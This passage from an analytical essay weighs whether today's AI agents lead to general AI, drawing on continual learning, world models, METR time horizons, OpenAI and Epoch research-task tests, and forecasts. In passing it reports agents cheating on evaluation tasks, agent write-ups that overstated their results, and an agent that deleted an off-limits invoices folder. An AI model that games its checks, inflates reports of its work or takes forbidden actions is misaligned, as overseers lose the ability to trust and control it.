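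Patel (2025), who interviews many AI researchers on his podcast, reached a similar view by trying to use language models at work. He spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. A model's suggestions improved after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but by the end of the session it had lost what it had learned about his style. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, which would not teach anyone to play, however good the notes became. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as a person does.

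### Whether notes and retraining are enough

Written notes work well for anything a person can state, such as a rule that the invoices folder is off limits, but less well for skills. They also often leave out reasons. Patel found that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had made together because its summary of the session didn't explain why they had made it.

An agent that relies on notes can still do part of a job. In September 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) carried an advertisement for an agent that Patel's team uses. The agent matches his comments to moments in a rough cut, consults a file of his preferences and suggests edits. A sponsor's message is not neutral evidence, but this one describes the kind of work Patel had found hard to hand over a year earlier.

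Retraining goes further because it changes the weights. In the same episode, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, described how the programming tool Cursor updates its model. According to 张's Chinese account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Cursor tests a new version every five hours, releasing it if it has improved and discarding it otherwise.

That works for one model that everyone shares, but repeatedly making small updates for a single company or job is harder. O'Neill said that after a few hundred such updates, models trained on examples begin to lose general abilities learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less and so preserves more of those abilities, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, chief technologist of the AI company Zyphra, added that a model trained indefinitely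 from the same starting point eventually stops improving, which is why developers keep training new ones from scratch. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but a cure would have to work in models as large as those in use.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's 2025 essay, argued that the gap is one of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. In a November 2025 quotation on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the researcher Ilya Sutskever described the second weakness more starkly, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

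So notes and retraining narrow the gap but don't close it. Millidge, O'Neill and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who was the third guest, expect the time between new versions to shrink from months to days and eventually hours. They would then consider continual learning solved. But even an hourly update to a shared model wouldn't teach it what one employer wants unless the update included that employer's work, and training a separate copy for each employer brings back the problem of forgetting. To learn a receptionist's job over several months, an agent would need to learn from few examples without losing what it already knew.

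### What changed Patel's mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) said on 13 November that he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He still thinks models can't learn on the job. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, "but it can't be my video editor".

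Patel has changed his mind about how much this matters for AI research. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Progress was fastest where a computer or an expert can check a result, and Patel thinks AI research is full of such results. For example, developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen. They also care much more about whether a method works than about why it works. An agent that can't learn an editor's job might therefore still help build one that can, by doing AI research. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

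An *AI 2027* author had made much the same argument in reply to Patel's 2025 essay. He agreed that continual learning was missing, but expected that once AIs took over the research, an advance that seemed due in 2032 would arrive within months.

One of Patel's readers, Cindy Wu, objected that someone first has to define the measure, and that a model can raise its score without gaining the ability the score is meant to measure. Patel answered that some measures capture learning itself, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. That is a good test, but a game gives clear feedback and lets the player start again, while most of what an editor needs to learn comes from a few vague comments on finished work.

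Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run AI experiments. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't produce models that are very different in kind. Patel's best reply comes from an AI researcher he knows, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining ideas they already had. Persistent agents could find a way to achieve continual learning if it requires a similar combination of existing ideas, but more experiments may not help much if it requires an idea that nobody has had.

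### World models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI. He thinks an intelligent agent needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how the agent's actions would change that. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build systems with world models.

Part of his argument concerns data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. A large language model trains on a similar amount of text, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. The child learns by watching that an unsupported cup will fall, while the model is trained on descriptions of falling cups. The comparison shows that people learn from a rich source of data that text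 doesn't contain. It doesn't show how much of that data an agent needs for office work, and people who have been blind from birth receive far less of it but are no less intelligent.

LeCun also thinks that predicting every detail of a video is wasteful, because nobody needs to know how each leaf on a tree will move. In the design he favours, called JEPA, one network turns video into a shorter, abstract description, and another predicts the description of what is hidden or comes next. To plan, the system predicts where several sequences of actions would lead and takes the first step of the one predicted to end closest to its goal. It then uses new camera input to plan again.

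The best-known evidence for this design is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun was still there. It learned a good deal about motion from more than a million hours of video, so it then needed only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it succeeded about 65 to 80% of the time at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in laboratories where it had not trained. But these tasks were short and far simpler than running an office.

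Silver and Sutton also want agents to have world models, and they give another reason not to rely on text alone. An agent trained on texts from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on texts from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People improved on each way of thinking by testing it against the world. An agent that learns only from human answers can inherit mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

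Recent results count against the strongest version of LeCun's claim, that language models can't acquire a useful model of an unfamiliar world. To get its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra had to discover how each new environment worked. Those environments are small and digital, so the score is only weak evidence about physical objects such as cups. Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots will follow the same path as language models, first imitating huge numbers of examples and then practising in simulation. If he is right, robots may need different data more than a different design.

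Vedder's recipe includes part of what LeCun asks for, because a simulator is a world model that people have written by hand. Their disagreement is over where the world model should come from and whether a language model can work alongside it. This disagreement matters less for some definitions of general AI. Legg's minimal AGI, for example, might have to predict from a video whether a stack of plates will fall, but it wouldn't have to carry the plates.

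### Small errors over many steps

LeCun is also the best-known advocate of a mathematical argument against language models. A model writes one word or part of a word at a time. If each has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of length *n* stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The same reasoning applies to an agent's steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors at different steps are independent, and every step has to be right, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

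That calculation assumes the agent never corrects its errors. If it catches and fixes nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 ends in a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps becomes 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

| Steps | No repair | Nine errors in ten repaired |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

With repair, the chance of success still declines, but the agent can work about ten times as long before it falls to the same level. The argument therefore shows that long tasks need either very reliable steps or good checks, but not that a language model can't provide them.

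The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme example. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If each line had a 99% chance of being right and errors could not be fixed, the chance that all 76,000 were right would be about one in 10³³². A model can produce such a proof because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again.

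Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. When an agent used one fruit fly to represent a whole group, its answer looked right, so nothing prompted a correction. Some errors can't be undone even when someone notices them.

The assumption that errors are independent is also usually false, and dropping it can make the result better or worse. Suppose an agent understands 90% of its tasks and makes no errors on them, but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the rest. It still averages 99% accuracy per step, but it finishes about 90% of its 100-step tasks without having to correct any errors, because its errors are concentrated in the other 10%.

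The disadvantage is that trying again no longer helps, because an agent that has misunderstood a task will probably misunderstand it again. If errors were independent, three attempts with a 37% chance each would give about a 75% chance of at least one success, provided someone could tell which attempt had worked. Shared misunderstandings also make checks less effective. If half of an agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that its reviewer shares, and the reviewer catches nine in ten of the others, it catches only 45% overall. The lasting error rate is then 0.55% per step, and the chance of finishing 100 steps falls from 90% to about 58%. This is a reason for caution with teams of agents that all run on the same model. Tests on long tasks are a better guide than these calculations because they include whatever correlations and repairs actually occur.

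### Whether models can produce anything new

An older criticism is that language models only recombine what they have seen. In a widely cited 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together pieces of language based on how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Many people took this to mean that a model could never discover anything.

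In 2026, AI proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. One was the Millennium Prize problem solved in 88 hours. Another was the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved in November. Byrnes had used a proof of that hypothesis as his example of an undiscovered idea.

These results refute the claim that a model can produce only what people already knew, and the weaker claim that recombining known ideas can't achieve anything important. Patel attributes AI's success in mathematics to persistence and an unusual ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. If that is recombination, it was enough to settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and human mathematicians also recombine ideas.

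Silver and Sutton made a more careful claim, that imitating people is not enough by itself because human data doesn't contain new theorems. Their example of a better method was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. The mathematics of 2026 doesn't refute this claim, because developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too, so the results don't show what imitation alone could have done.

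Another version of the view that still holds up is that present agents lack the ability to ask important new questions. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or start new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, so lacking it may not hold back AI research. This is a good argument that AI can be useful without the ability, but it doesn't refute Ord's claim. A system would need to ask such questions to meet Hassabis's definition of general AI.

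The ability to form new concepts is hard to train because nobody can quickly check whether a new concept is good. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discuss how confirming a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. O'Neill gives the example of Alec Radford at OpenAI, who turned to predicting the next word in large amounts of text while DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. O'Neill describes this as a leap of intuition that no existing measure would have pointed to.

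Hassabis's Einstein Test avoids the wait by using a breakthrough whose value is already known. Patel suggests a harder version, in which the system is trained on nothing written after 1700. Success would be strong evidence of originality, but failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1700 and a model trained on so little might be weak at everything.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) has lost patience with sceptics who name a new test each time AI passes the last one. Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. His complaint is fair when applied to anyone who once said that and now asks for something else. It applies less to Ord's claim, which concerns a different ability, but those who rely on that claim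 should say now what would change their minds. For example, the evidence could be that AI proposes a definition and mathematicians adopt it because it helps them, without a company promoting it.

### A survey and two changed forecasts

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. When asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would lead to general AI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. People often cite this as evidence that experts consider language models a dead end.

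The answers support only the narrower claim that scaling alone is unlikely to produce general AI. Adding continual learning to a language model is more than scaling, so a researcher who expects companies to add it soon could have answered "very unlikely" and still expect general AI within a few years. The respondents were also not a random sample of the field, and they answered before the mathematical results of 2026.

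Some prominent sceptics have since changed their minds about agents. Wiblin (2026) recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Karpathy changed his mind about whether agents are useful, which doesn't settle whether they will become general. Wiblin finds the evidence that AI is accelerating less decisive than it first appears, partly because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

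Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects full automation to be a long way off. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion from November 2026, gives his median date as 2040, meaning that he thinks it as likely to come before that year as after it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence in 2027. They disagree mainly about how much AI can speed up its own development. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI does all AI research, it will quickly overcome weaknesses such as the need for so much data. Erdil doubts that better software alone could bring ten years of progress in six months when the supply of computing power is fixed and real-world data is limited. He puts the chance of such an acceleration over the next three years at 10 to 20%.

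Erdil's forecast has changed too. In April 2025, Patel interviewed him and a colleague under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades", or until about 2055. General AI and full automation are different milestones, so the two dates aren't strictly comparable. But full automation is usually harder because it includes physical work, so his timeline has probably shortened by at least 15 years in 19 months.

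In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Erdil agrees with much of the direction but disputes the speed. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone can also take the gaps seriously and expect them to close soon. Schulman says that people hail each new model as AGI and find it dumb after a month or so, and that this cycle might repeat many times. According to 张, Schulman nevertheless thinks AI could surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work done on computers in as little as three or four years.

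### Whether general AI is a destination at all

Erdil's 2040, Schulman's three or four years and the survey's 76% refer to different things. In *Stop Treating ‘AGI’ as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that "AGI" is too contested a term to be a good basis for choosing goals. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an "illusion of consensus", in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word for it. Another is assuming the goal is neutral between different people's values. They want researchers to state specific goals, accept that several goals may be worthwhile, and involve more communities in choosing them.

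Defenders of the term can point to Legg's two-stage test, which is specific enough for a system to fail. But nobody else has to accept his threshold, and a company can choose an easier one and announce success sooner. The objection is therefore strong when someone asks whether agents lead to "AGI" without saying which definition they mean.

Disagreement over what "general AI" means weakens the arguments about missing abilities much less, because people can test for those abilities without using the term. A clinic could give an agent a receptionist's job for six months, correct it as it would a new employee, and compare its mistakes in the first and last months. The clinic could use the result to decide whether to keep the agent, and researchers would learn something about continual learning even if they never agreed on what to call a system that passed.

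## What measurements of agents at work show

Most measurements of agents cover jobs much shorter than a six-month trial in a clinic, which would be expensive. The best known is METR's time horizon, which compares models by the length of task they can complete. People often cite its rapid growth as evidence that today's agents are on the way to general AI.

### From human timing to a fitted curve

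METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do a task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so if three people succeed in two, four and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives the example of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies without changing what it does, which takes people about eight hours.

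Agents then attempt the same tasks with the same instructions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six separate runs per task, with software scoring each as a pass or a failure. People also check suspicious runs, in case an agent has passed by cheating.

METR next fits a curve that relates task length to the chance of success. It assumes that the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) are (*h*/*t*)^*b*, where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the agent passes half the time, and *b* is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *b* that best match the agent's results. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

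horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

At a 50% success rate the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is simply *h*. At 80% the bracket equals a quarter.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the tasks, and agents usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, much less that anyone should let it. With a 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success can still vary between tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

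### One model, two horizons

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is no longer a leading model, but METR has analysed its results in unusual detail. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. Cutting a task to a tenth of its length then multiplies the odds of success by 10^0.6, or about four, from 1:1 on a 12-hour task to 4:1 (80%) on a task of about 1.2 hours.

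The slope matters more as the required success rate rises. The table compares Opus 4.6 with a hypothetical model that has the same 50% horizon and a steeper slope.

| Success rate | Horizon with slope 0.6 | Horizon with slope 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 3 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

The figures in the bottom row aren't measurements. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The fitting method also makes the slope shallower, because the curve flattens to allow for agents' occasional failures on very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from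 12 hours to nine even though the results were better.

The 50% horizon is more useful for judging agents that might discover things, and the 80% horizon is more useful for judging agents that might replace employees. Someone looking for a proof can run an agent ten times and keep an attempt that a proof checker accepts, so a 50% success rate is enough. A clinic can't make ten attempts at booking the same patient, so it needs an agent that is more likely to succeed the first time.

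### Why METR distrusts horizons above 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To measure an agent's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent passes and some slightly longer ones that it fails. None of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest.

METR also had few long tasks. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those, so the other lengths were estimates. As a result, METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate to eight hours or to 20. Timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee suspects that many programmers would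 have to quit their jobs to take part.

METR published a new version on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months.

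The 16-hour warning was about the old tasks, so it may not apply to the new figure. But changing the tasks can change a model's measured horizon even when the model stays the same. When METR last changed them, in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the older data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

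The same proportional increase in the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared that with how long it takes people. Between two minutes and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rises with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. Current models can already do much longer tasks than those in this range, but there could be similar ranges among tasks that take weeks, where nobody has measured how difficulty changes with length.

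If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. That would strongly support the idea that better models can make agents much more autonomous with much the same harness. The measurement would still not cover learning on the job, because every task comes with complete instructions and the agent starts each one afresh.

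### Research tasks inside OpenAI

AI companies can also measure agents on the work their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

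These tasks are much closer to real work than METR's, but OpenAI doesn't control which ones its researchers hand over. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' progress if researchers give them harder tasks as they improve, and overstates it if researchers learn what agents are good at and hand over more of that work.

Scoring real work is difficult too. The Rundown AI points out that the success charts in OpenAI's previous report, from September, excluded uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. In the same report, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene, so a success rate that includes assisted work is weak evidence of what agents can do alone.

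OpenAI's results are most relevant to the research route, in which agents help people build general AI. Progress on that route depends on whether the tasks agents can't do delay the rest of the work.

### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave agents the more ambitious goal of inventing a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 70, the agents' methods would have raised it to 53 and 50.4 respectively.

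The agents' write-ups also overstated their findings, so a manager who read only the write-ups would have thought the research was going better than it was. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about invention.

The test compared the agents with a single published method. This was a demanding standard, because researchers usually publish what worked, not their typical attempts. A human team with the same budget might also have fallen well short. The test shows that these two models couldn't reliably replace good researchers, but not how far they were behind an ordinary one.

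Kirgis and colleagues found something similar by another method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents two unpublished research questions and had the researchers who had worked on those questions judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the judges rejected both results. The judges knew the questions better than anyone, but they may also have favoured their own approach, and two questions are a very small sample.

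METR's November tests also included work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How these results fit together

Task length measures only part of what makes work difficult. This is one reason agents can finish a week of programming but fail more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks and produce almost nothing when asked for a new method. Programming a well-specified tool for a week involves hundreds of steps, but the agent can run the program after each one. Choosing a promising research question might take an experienced person ten minutes, but nobody may know for a year whether it was a good choice.

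A clear measure of success isn't always enough either. Epoch's agents could measure how well their methods worked but still didn't find a good one, seemingly because they had to find a new technique rather than apply known ones.

People can also supply what an agent lacks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Fable 5 was much more useful for speeding up an existing program alongside a person than for inventing a method on its own in Epoch's test, where it managed 2%. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

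A success rate of 46% can matter a great deal without coming close to automating research. Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours. If agents finish 46 of them, people still have 162 hours of work instead of 300. Even if the agents worked instantly and nobody checked their work, the project would go only 1.85 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, agents would have to finish 90 of the tasks. Agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone, so the real gain could be larger, but checking their work would reduce it.

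### Whether AI research is speeding up

The most direct evidence for the research route would be faster progress in AI as a whole. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) looked for this at one company, with access to internal data. Cotra (2026) summarises the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. By her account, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and automation is probably the main reason they are still improving at that pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

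Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than two times. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in software depends on the square root of each, so labour has to increase four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12 times.

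The answer depends on how much labour is assumed to matter relative to experiments. For software to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must increase 6.25-fold if the two matter equally, but a fourfold increase is enough if labour counts for two-thirds. The staff estimates don't settle this, since people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

The larger problem is that outsiders can't check the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public measure of progress is an internal version of an index that combines benchmark scores. So the assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but weaker evidence that they are improving faster at things benchmarks don't capture, such as choosing research questions.

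### Tidy tests and messy work

Most benchmarks set a clear goal that software can check, and the agent that deleted the invoices could have met such a goal. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Wiblin reviewed this gap in July 2026 and listed its nature as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI. He looked at some odd attempts to measure it, including simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These experiments include problems that most benchmarks leave out, such as a supplier who doesn't reply. Their results are hard to turn into a trend because no two shops have the same problems, and even a good manager's results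 vary from month to month.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the gap by comparing forecasts based on METR's horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecasts imply a horizon for the same models that is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes.

Some of that gap may come from the tasks rather than the agents. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible as stated, no agent can complete more than 80% of them, and its 80% horizon will be close to zero. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to impossible tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon at work is probably about two or three hours, compared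 with about a week on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and the scoring differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

In November, Epoch ran a more direct trial, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The group tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top scorers on its index of AI capabilities.

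If general AI must be able to do most jobs, that result is evidence against the claim that it has already arrived. It is weaker evidence under Legg's definition of minimal AGI, since many people would also fail Epoch's standard. The result also doesn't show how close the agents came to succeeding, because an agent that does nine-tenths of a task well and gets the rest wrong fails just as one that never understood the request does.

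### Who misjudged the pace

Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts, published in October 2026, found that forecasters had mostly underestimated AI progress, despite this gap. Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders overestimated it, and only slightly.

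Some forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

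A METR researcher made a similar mistake about time horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the researcher recalls predicting a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and the researcher concluded that the prediction was already too low. A time horizon of a working week in November is at the upper end of the predicted range.

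Naam's comparison, however, finds that the *AI 2027* scenario erred in the other direction, implying 80% horizons more than 100 times longer than those inside OpenAI and Google. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated progress on benchmarks while overestimating how well agents would do real work. Revenue complicates this explanation, because customers pay for help with real work, not for benchmark scores. But an agent can be worth paying for even if someone has to step in half the time.

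Todd's scoring is a good reason to distrust a forecast that assumes progress will soon slow down. It is only weak evidence for moving every forecast of general AI earlier by the same amount, because the forecasts that proved too low were about benchmarks, revenue and other things people could count within 18 months, and nobody has yet been able to score a forecast about AI learning a job.

### Results that would favour each side

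Several of these measurements come with a threshold, so the two sides could say in advance which results would count as evidence. The table's thresholds for inventing a method, employee-standard work and faster research come from the studies or from Anthropic, and the others are suggestions.

| Measurement | Would favour the view that present agents lead to general AI | Would favour the view that something is missing |
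|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Agents finish year-long projects, and the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one | The horizon reaches months while success on real tasks stays where it is |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Agents complete 90% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, including code that serves models | The rate stalls well below that, or rises only for work such as monitoring |
| Inventing a method | Agents match the full gain of several human methods they have never seen | New models still achieve only a small fraction of the gain |
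| Epoch's work tasks | A model meets the employee standard, then does so in other workplaces | Models keep topping the index without meeting it |
| Speed of AI research | Progress stays at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, because of AI | Progress returns to its old pace once the easy improvements run out |

The question in the last row is already partly answered. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The company said in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Cotra also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If AI research is still progressing at only about twice that earlier rate in November 2027, the acceleration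 will have happened without compounding.

These tests all measure single agents or the work of one company, so a good result in any row would provide little evidence about networks of agents with different owners. A good result in the first row would also provide little evidence about learning on the job.
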